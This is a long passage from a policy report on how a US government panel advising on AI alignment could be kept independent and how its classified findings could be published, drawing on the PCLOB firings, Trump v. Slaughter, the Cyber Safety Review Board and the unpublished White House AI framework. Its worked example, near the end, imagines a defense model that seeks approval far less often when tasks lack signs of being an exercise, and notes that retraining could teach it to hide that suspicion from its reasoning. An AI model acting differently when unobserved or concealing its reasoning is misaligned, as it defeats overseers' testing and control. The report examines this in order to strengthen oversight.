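On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. They did not, and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat also lost her seat, which left the Republican Beth Williams as the only active member of a board that needs three for a quorum. Brookings noted that Williams or the staff could still issue a report on the surveillance study already under way, but the board could not.

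LeBlanc and Felten sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May. He held that Congress had intended to restrict dismissals and could lawfully do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025). Without such restrictions, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

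An appeals court suspended a lower court judge's ruling on July 1. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges reasoned that the board's statute does not expressly limit the removal of its members. They wrote that courts infer such a limit only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the board analyzes and advises. That reasoning would apply directly to an alignment panel, so its drafters would have to write any protection against removal into the statute.

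The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case. When it resumed in November 2026, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had signaled the board's independence by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting the 2004 law's provision that members served at the President's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

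### What protection remains lawful

The Supreme Court decided that similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause that the law recognized. Six justices held that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will, because they make binding rules, enforce them and file lawsuits for the United States. The justices overruled almost all of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection. They left only its observation that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under this limit on Congress.

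An advisory panel has a reasonable claim to that exception, but it is far from secure. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate of Congress against private parties, and such a panel only studies and recommends. But the appeals court had already placed the PCLOB in the executive branch and treated its members as senior officers who answer only to the President. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the dissenting justices thought the ruling also threatened the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone.

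Drafters face a trade-off between protecting the panel's members from dismissal and giving the panel access to developers' systems. If Congress let the panel force developers to hand over models and logs, a court could more easily find that its members exercised executive power and strike down their protection. A safer arrangement would give the compulsory powers to a department and let the panel see what the department collected. The statute should state the protection against dismissal explicitly and provide that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that clause down.

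The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other tools that Congress still has after the ruling, including Senate confirmation, quorum rules and supermajority votes. Quorum rules can restrain a regulator by stopping it from acting with too few members, but they would harm an advisory body, as the PCLOB's experience shows. An alignment panel should have a low quorum, and any remaining member should be able to finish a study the panel has opened.

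Congress could also require the President to give reasons before a dismissal, although a notice rule works only if it is enforced. By Brookings' count, Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

Moving the panel into the legislative branch would protect its members better than any of these rules. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that congressional appointees may gather information and investigate to support legislation, but may not enforce the law. A panel modeled on the Medicare commission would stay within that limit, and the President would have no role in choosing or dismissing its members. The President would still control the agencies that hold the classified information, so this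 design is better suited to studying companies' models than military ones.

### The Salt Typhoon inquiry

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had less protection than the PCLOB because it was based on an executive order. President Biden's administration set it up in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to find the causes of major computer intrusions. Its members included private experts and officials from agencies such as the Defense Department and the NSA. In a 2024 report, the board called Chinese hackers' theft of official email from Microsoft's systems "preventable" and blamed a series of security failures at the company. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised.

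By January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone companies. The hackers had listened to some calls and obtained a nearly complete list of the numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. DHS then ended the membership of all its advisory committees, and the inquiry stopped. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes an internal memo of January 20 that cited the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Krebs on Security (2025) reported that all 15 board members lost their seats, while heise online's *"Gift" to China* reported that only members from outside government did.

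The order covered every DHS committee, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress this study. It is much stronger evidence that an inquiry can end by accident when its members have no tenure and nobody is required to finish their work. Later that year, according to Cybersecurity Dive, Democratic senators complained to the homeland security secretary that the missing report deprived the public of a full account of the intrusions. A former member of two other DHS committees argued in Columbia University's *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that dismissing everyone would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear.

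DHS asked Congress in 2023 to write the board into law, but Congress had not done so when lawmakers proposed a new version in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to study major incidents. The new board could open an inquiry by majority vote, and the bill would set rules on its members' access to information and conflicts of interest.

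Such a statute would make the institution harder to abolish, but its members could still leave or lose their posts during a case. For an alignment panel, Congress could also require that the evidence go to GAO and the relevant committees if a study stops for more than 60 days, so that ending an inquiry would not hide what it had found.

### Clearances, contracts and access

Officials can also exclude a panel member by revoking a clearance, as Oppenheimer's case showed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide discretion over clearances, and judges rarely second-guess the reasons for a particular decision. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

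Federal law already forbids officials from revoking a clearance in reprisal for lawful whistleblowing. Congress could extend that protection to anything a member writes or votes for on the panel, and require written reasons for any revocation and review by an inspector general outside the agency. A deadline for new clearances would also matter, because an agency can keep a member from classified work by taking a year to process the paperwork.

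Contracts are easier to end because the government can normally cancel one for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far. Congress could require six months' notice and set aside enough money to complete open studies, which would have spared JASON its sudden loss of funding in 2019. No contract can remove the worry academics on a panel may have about their universities' federal research grants. In 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's. A professor might hesitate to sign a report critical of the government alone, so members should usually publish under the panel's name.

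The least visible way to punish an advisory body is to send it files late or not at all. The PCLOB's statute provides a useful remedy for evidence held outside government. The board can ask the attorney general for a subpoena, and the attorney general must either issue it or explain the refusal in writing and notify the judiciary committees. An alignment panel could use the same procedure to obtain developers' logs, while the attorney general would keep the power to compel disclosure.

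### Who receives the report

A panel that reports to one agency head can discuss details freely and may see its advice carried out quickly, but that official can shelve the report. A 2026 draft bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner would have the commerce secretary set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. Its members would need a way to report their conclusions without going through the secretary if he disliked them.

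An advisory body that reports to the White House gives its advice to the president, who can settle disputes between agencies, but this also makes it easier for White House staff to edit its reports. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was still part of the Executive Office of the President, they made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest in May 2007.

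Congress can hold hearings, change the law and cut a program's budget, and it has less reason than the executive branch to protect an agency from embarrassment. But agencies may treat a panel that reports only to Congress as an opponent, and lawmakers cannot immediately switch off a faulty model.

It is better for an alignment panel to report to both the agency and Congress than to only one of them. Inspectors general already reach both on urgent matters. When one reports an especially serious problem, the agency head has seven days to pass the report to Congress and may add comments. An alignment panel could send its findings to both on the same day, after giving the agency a short period to correct errors. The agency could then act at once and could not claim that it had never received the warning.

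Reporting classified findings to Congress requires more care. Members can see classified information because of their office, without a background check, but their staff need clearances. The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, which oversees the spy agencies, and an armed services committee, which oversees the Defense Department. A finding about a model that both the spy agencies and the department use would have to go to all four committees, in secure rooms. For the Pentagon's most sensitive programs, the law lets the secretary of defense restrict reports to the senior members of the defense committees.

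A clearance does not give an adviser the right to take a secret to any of these people. The closest existing route comes from a 1998 law for whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. The committees learned of the complaint's existence from the inspector general.

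A clause for the alignment panel could prevent that kind of dispute by naming the committees, defining a briefing to them as an authorized disclosure, and letting the agency specify how to protect the material but not whether to share it. Presidents of both parties have claimed constitutional authority over such disclosures, so the panel's right to brief the committees would also depend on committee leaders willing to insist on it.

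### Independence from industry

Companies can influence a panel through shares, consulting fees and future jobs, as the dispute over NSCAI's chairman showed. Federal ethics rules already cover some of this. A part-time adviser who counts as a special government employee may usually work on a matter involving a particular company while holding up to $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. On broader matters, committee members may give advice that affects their outside employer along with the rest of its industry, but this exception does not cover stock they hold in that employer. Many staff at AI companies hold shares worth far more than $15,000, so they would need a waiver or have to recuse themselves from much of the work.

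Agencies can grant waivers when the need for a person's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, and in a field as small as alignment they would be tempted to grant many. It would be better to limit the number of conflicted members from the start. Congress barred people directly involved in providing Medicare services from forming a majority of the Medicare commission, and required a system for publicly disclosing members' interests. An alignment panel should go further and exclude current employees and shareholders of frontier developers from voting seats, though they could still testify. Members could also agree not to consult for a developer during their term or for a year afterward.

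Full-time members would find these limits easier to accept, since the panel would pay their salaries. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) proposes a mix of full-time and part-time members for that board, with a public process for handling conflicts. The same mix would suit an AI panel well, because part-time members would bring recent experience and full-time members could take over a case when others had to withdraw.

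The Pentagon's Project Meridian, by contrast, is led partly by people with a financial interest in its recommendations. In September 2026, Hegseth chose Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead the study of future warfare. El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026) reports that Musk's SpaceX had won more than $8 billion in defense contracts that year. Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that the panel was an illegal advisory committee and that 19 of its 21 members came from the private sector. The Pentagon had said in October that MITRE, which manages the work, was responsible for the recommendations and that conflict-of-interest safeguards applied. Even if that is correct, readers will find it hard to trust the panel's weapons recommendations when some of its leaders sell weapons.

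Members who sold all their shares would still depend on developers if those companies decided which models they saw. A company could put pressure on the panel without making threats, for example by sending its next model only a week before the report is due or by offering a friendlier evaluator more time. The panel could reduce this pressure by getting models through government contracts or CAISI, paying for its own computing, and refusing any agreement that gave a developer approval over its conclusions. It could also list in each annual report which companies had refused a request and how long the others took to answer.

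### The risk of being ignored

Critics of protecting advisers' independence can reasonably ask why an official would listen to people he did not choose, cannot dismiss and never asked for help. In 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The National Academies paid for a quick review from their own funds, so no sponsor could stop it. The review concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger, but the EPA repealed the finding anyway.

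That case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the administration had already made up its mind and would probably have ignored even a report it had commissioned. The CSRB is better evidence for the critics. It had almost no insulation, yet Microsoft accepted its criticism in full, and the presence of senior officials on the board must have helped. A panel of outsiders with a guaranteed budget but no allies in government might have written the same report and had it politely dismissed.

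Members whose posts and funding are secure can still meet the officials they advise every month without losing their independence. Agencies could send non-voting liaison officers to meetings, and the sponsor would reserve most of the panel's working time for its own questions. The panel should also have some way to make it awkward for officials to disregard its advice silently. The PCLOB's statute requires the board to report to Congress any proposal that it advised against and the government carried out anyway. Under a similar rule, an official who deployed a model against the alignment panel's advice would know that the decision would appear in the panel's next report to Congress.

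## What could be published

A cleared panel might have no right to publish a finding even if its members voted unanimously to do so. The agencies whose classified information appears in a report decide how much of the report the public can read, and a warning sent to Congress may never be made public.

### Who decides that a finding is secret

Under Executive Order 13526, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify new information. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and the information must fit one of eight categories. Most alignment findings would fall under the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security, or under related scientific and technological matters. Reports about a foreign laboratory would usually fall under intelligence sources and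 methods.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. It therefore does not normally cover a developer's training logs while they stay with the company, although nuclear-weapon data is an exception. Officials could still classify the government's own analysis of those logs.

Officials are not supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs protection. They also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of harmless information. The rule about embarrassment would matter a great deal to an alignment panel, since a report on a model that did not follow its operators' instructions is likely to embarrass whoever bought the model.

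The rule is hard to enforce because an embarrassing file often contains something sensitive as well. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing secret equipment on the plane, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. About half a century later, relatives obtained a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force could have meant to protect other details of the bomber and its mission. An alignment panel's report on a failed model would similarly mix embarrassing details with sensitive ones.

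### Why members cannot release their own report

Members of an advisory panel normally have no authority to classify anything, but they must follow the decisions of officials who do. If a member summarizes the classified part of a log, the summary is classified too, even if it is in the member's own words. Only the official who classified the log, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with declassification authority can lift the restriction. A report that drew on files from the NSA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department would need approval from all three. A member who published without that approval could lose their clearance and face prosecution.

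The National Academies finished *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System*, a study for the Department of Homeland Security, in 2007. The Academies believed the report contained nothing secret, but the department classified all of it. After long discussions, the department approved the report for release in 2012, except for several pages that only cleared readers may see. Until then, utility engineers without clearances could not read the analysis, including its warning that attackers could black out large regions for weeks or months.

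### Annexes, summaries and marked paragraphs

A panel can avoid much of this delay by planning for publication before it writes. The simplest method is to put classified material in an annex. Members first agree on findings they can state without classified details and write the main report around them. They put the supporting evidence in the annex, with numbered references so that cleared readers can check each finding. Security reviewers then read both parts, mainly to check that the main report reveals nothing in the annex. The public gets the main report, and the agency and Congress get both. Executive Order 13526 tells officials to use a classified addendum, where practicable, if only a small part of a document is classified.

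ODNI used a classified annex in June 2023 for a report on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the origin of COVID-19. The public part described how the intelligence agencies disagreed about where the virus came from. It confirmed that several of the institute's researchers had been ill in the autumn of 2019 but did not name them, although Congress had asked for the names in the law that required the report. ODNI kept other information in the annex to protect sources and methods. It said the annex was consistent with the public assessments, but outside readers could not check that claim.

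If nearly all of a report is secret, a summary written for release works better than a redacted copy, whose gaps would show where the secrets were. Members finish the classified report, then choose the conclusions the public most needs, and one of them writes these up as a new text. The agencies that supplied the information review the summary, and the whole panel confirms that it still matches the full report.

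A commission of outside experts led by Donald Rumsfeld took this approach in July 1998, when it assessed the ballistic missile threat to the United States. Its classified report was about 300 pages, and its public summary was about 30. In the summary, all nine members agreed that North Korea or Iran could threaten the country with a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. The summary left out most of the intelligence behind this judgment, so outside scientists could not test it. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The launch made the warning seem more credible, but it did not show whether the members had reasoned well from the secret evidence.

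Marking each paragraph from the first draft takes more discipline. Before drafting, the panel gets a classification guide listing which facts are classified and at what level. Authors mark each paragraph as they write it, with U for unclassified, S for Secret and so on, and record which source document requires the mark. They keep classified and unclassified facts in separate paragraphs, because a single Secret number makes the whole paragraph Secret. Reviewers can then concentrate on the paragraphs marked as classified, though they must also check whether unclassified facts reveal classified information when read together.

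Classified documents are supposed to carry these marks, which probably helped ODNI release a National Intelligence Council assessment in May 2025, when it was only four weeks old. The assessment covered whether Venezuela's government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua, and ODNI released it in response to a records request. Censors removed some of the evidence but left in the main judgment, that the government probably was not directing the gang, and the FBI's partial disagreement. Gabbard still dismissed the council's two leaders about a week later, so a quick release does not protect the people who wrote the document.

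An alignment panel would do best to mark paragraphs from the start, whichever format it chose. This would make an annex or summary much easier to prepare, and an official who wanted to withhold an unmarked paragraph would have to explain why.

### Prepublication review

Cleared people also need the government's permission to publish some of their own writing. Everyone with a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, and must check with the government when unsure whether something is classified. People given access to compartmented intelligence also sign Form 4414. They must submit for review anything they write that draws on compartmented information or describes related activities, even after they leave. The CIA requires its staff to submit a wider range of work.

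The Supreme Court upheld such agreements in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Six justices nevertheless held that Snepp had broken his agreement and must hand over everything he earned from the book.

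Five former government and military employees later argued that the review rules at four agencies were so vague and slow that they violated the First Amendment. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court relied on *Snepp* and found the rules reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Because the courts are unlikely to fix the delays, Congress or the agencies would have to.

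Under Form 4414, an agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days. Short articles can take less time, but books often take much longer. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and one of the plaintiffs in *Edgar*, waited about 11 months for the agency to clear one of his books.

Even six weeks is a long time in AI research, where another team may publish the same result first. Authors must not show a draft to uncleared people before the review ends, which could exclude students and foreign co-authors from work they helped to do. Alignment researchers would also find it harder than most advisers to keep their panel work separate from their own research. A physicist can usually tell whether a paper concerns warheads, but someone who studies deception in language models would be doing similar work at a university and on the panel, and might not know whether an idea came from a secret log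 or a conference talk.

Some good researchers would refuse to join on these terms. The panel could recruit more of them by giving each member a written list of topics that need no review and by guaranteeing a decision on research papers within ten working days. The reviewer should not work for the office whose system the panel is studying. Reviewers may remove only classified information, but an author who thinks they have removed too much has to appeal, sue or drop the passage, and most academics will drop it. Leaving some members uncleared would also help, because they could publish freely on the open parts of the panel's work.

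### Dividing one report

The imaginary Defense Department panel would have to make these choices about its network-defense model. The model asked for approval in 95 of 100 tasks that contained clues they were an exercise, but in only 60 of 100 without such clues. The panel could divide its report as follows.

| Material | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The counts of 95 and 60, the method in outline, and the conclusion that ordinary tests overstated the model's caution | The public | Other users need the warning, and the counts reveal nothing about a real network |
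| The advice that the model should not cut off computers without approval until the cause is clear | The public | The department should have to answer it openly |
| Exact wording of the clues, transcripts of simulated tasks and the model version | The developer, in confidence | Its engineers need to reproduce the fault, but an attacker could use the clues to manipulate the model |
| Logs of real work, network layouts and the names of military units | Cleared officials and members of Congress | An enemy could learn how the department detects and answers an attack |
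| The kinds of attack that lead the model to act without approval | Cleared officials, and developer staff with clearances | An attacker could provoke the model into cutting off healthy computers |

The panel should not give the developer every transcript. If engineers trained the model on all 100 tasks, it might learn to behave well only on those tasks, or to stop writing in its reasoning that it suspected the task was an exercise. The panel would then have no reliable way to check whether the repair had worked. It could hand over the transcripts from 50 tasks and keep the other 50 tasks for a second test.

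Naming the model is a harder decision. A hospital or bank that uses the same product would want to know, but the department may not want to reveal what defends its networks. That objection is weak if the department has already announced the contract. Otherwise, the panel could run the invented tasks on the commercial version and publish the result without mentioning the military. The developer should get notice first, perhaps 30 days, so that it can release a fix with the warning.

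Some of the secret material would become less sensitive over time. Once the developer had fixed the fault and the department had replaced the old version, the panel could ask for the attack types to be released. The network logs might need protection for much longer.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House recently showed how much officials may withhold when no law requires them to publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the framework for voluntary reviews under Trump's June 2026 executive order was complete by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials presented the framework at the White House to those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting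 agreed to the framework, which the administration did not plan to publish.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reported that industry sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model, or exactly which models qualified. The sources also found no standard for reporting incidents to the public.

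The administration argued for keeping the framework private because parts of the evaluations need to stay secret and security tests could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as adding that even if things were unclassified, officials were not "going to broadcast them to everyone". The first reason has some merit, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. Semafor's commentary *View* adds that early access to models could help American cyber offense and defense, which any government would want to keep private. But it also points out that regulators do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars.

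Critics from both left and right want the text released. More than 25 organizations, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a letter to the White House, first reported in Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. According to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition complains mainly about competition, because the largest laboratories have seen the rules while officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objects that outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good. Meanwhile, CAISI had stopped issuing reports on American models.

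Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal agencies on September 1. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any law or outside oversight. That may overstate the government's control, because participation is officially voluntary and outsiders cannot see how much pressure companies face. But outsiders cannot judge the pressure because the framework is secret, which supports his demand for publication.

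On October 30 the government refused to release any information on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that links to the government's letter. The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about who the order's "trusted partners" are. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

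The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by another statute, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The first exemption covers only properly classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark in August. But the remark may have referred to other documents, and an agency can classify a record after someone requests it if a senior official takes part personally. The law also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest. It is surprising that officials found no such sentence in seven pages they had discussed with private companies. A judge could read the document in private and order a partial release, but courts usually defer to the government on national security.

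The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names, because it says it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists. Officials could still have put the definitions, the steps of a review and the responsible offices in a public document, and the test thresholds in an annex. An alignment panel that advised on the framework could have proposed this but could not have published the framework itself.

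### Warning the public without helping an attacker

The panel should usually publish what a model did, how often and under what general conditions, but to limit misuse it should wait until the fault is fixed before explaining how to trigger it. The UK AI Security Institute has published how often models completed simulated attacks without explaining how to repeat them. Criminals could use a success rate to choose a model, but they could find that out for themselves, whereas a hospital cannot protect itself from a problem it has never heard of.

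Developers' trade secrets deserve less weight when safety is at stake. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, so the panel's statute would need to provide that authority. Congress has given such authority to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The board may publish trade secrets to protect health and safety. It must first notify the company and hear its comments, unless the delay would be dangerous. With a similar power, an alignment panel could disclose that a training method had produced deceptive behavior, while leaving out code and data that readers did not need. Companies might then share less, so the power would work best if they were also legally required to provide records.

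Protecting intelligence sources is the strongest reason for secrecy, because disclosure can get a person killed. Removing the source's name is not always enough. If only four people knew that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, an American announcement of the incident could lead investigators to the source. The panel might instead warn about the general fault and support the warning with an open experiment on another model. This would be slower and less persuasive than publishing the original evidence, but developers could still act on the warning.

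### Deadlines, appeals and public notices

A deadline for the public version would stop officials from holding a report indefinitely. The law behind ODNI's COVID-19 report allowed 90 days, and the office published it five days late, which compares well with the Academies' five years. But the names missing from ODNI's report show that a deadline cannot guarantee a full report. Presidents can also use exceptions to extend a deadline. Congress set an October 2017 deadline for releasing the remaining files on President Kennedy's assassination, and both Trump and Biden postponed parts of the release.

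For an alignment panel, a 60-day limit on agency review would be reasonable, with one 30-day extension that the agency head must sign. If the agency still had not answered, the panel should be able to publish the paragraphs its own security officer had marked unclassified. Agencies would object that the officer might miss a secret, and sometimes they would be right, but they would have had up to 90 days to find it themselves.

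Congress could also create a presumption of publication. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is required by law to make its reports public to the greatest extent consistent with protecting classified information. In 2014, the board persuaded intelligence agencies to declassify more than 100 facts for a report on a surveillance program. It succeeded partly because the agencies wanted to defend the program in public, so a panel with less welcome findings might get less declassified. The presumption would be stronger if reviewers had to explain each deletion in writing, including the damage they expected from disclosure.

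Members who disagreed with a deletion would need a way to appeal. Cleared people can already challenge a classification decision, first at the agency and then before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of senior officials from several departments. That panel has often released material that an agency wanted to withhold, but its cases can take years, which is too slow to help people who are already running a faulty model. An alignment panel would need a faster route, with a decision within 30 days and at least one technical adviser who understands the experiment. The President could still reverse the decision, but should have to do so in writing and send the reversal to Congress.

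The easiest reform would be a public notice that a classified report exists, so that journalists, researchers and members of Congress would know what to ask for. The Government Accountability Office already lists the titles of many reports that it cannot release in full. Protect Democracy, however, had to sue before the government disclosed even the title and length of the testing framework. An alignment panel could post each report's title, date, page count and next declassification review date within a week of finishing it. Readers might imagine something worse than the truth, and a foreign government could learn what had worried the panel, so the title would sometimes have to be bland. In rare cases an official might need to delay the notice.
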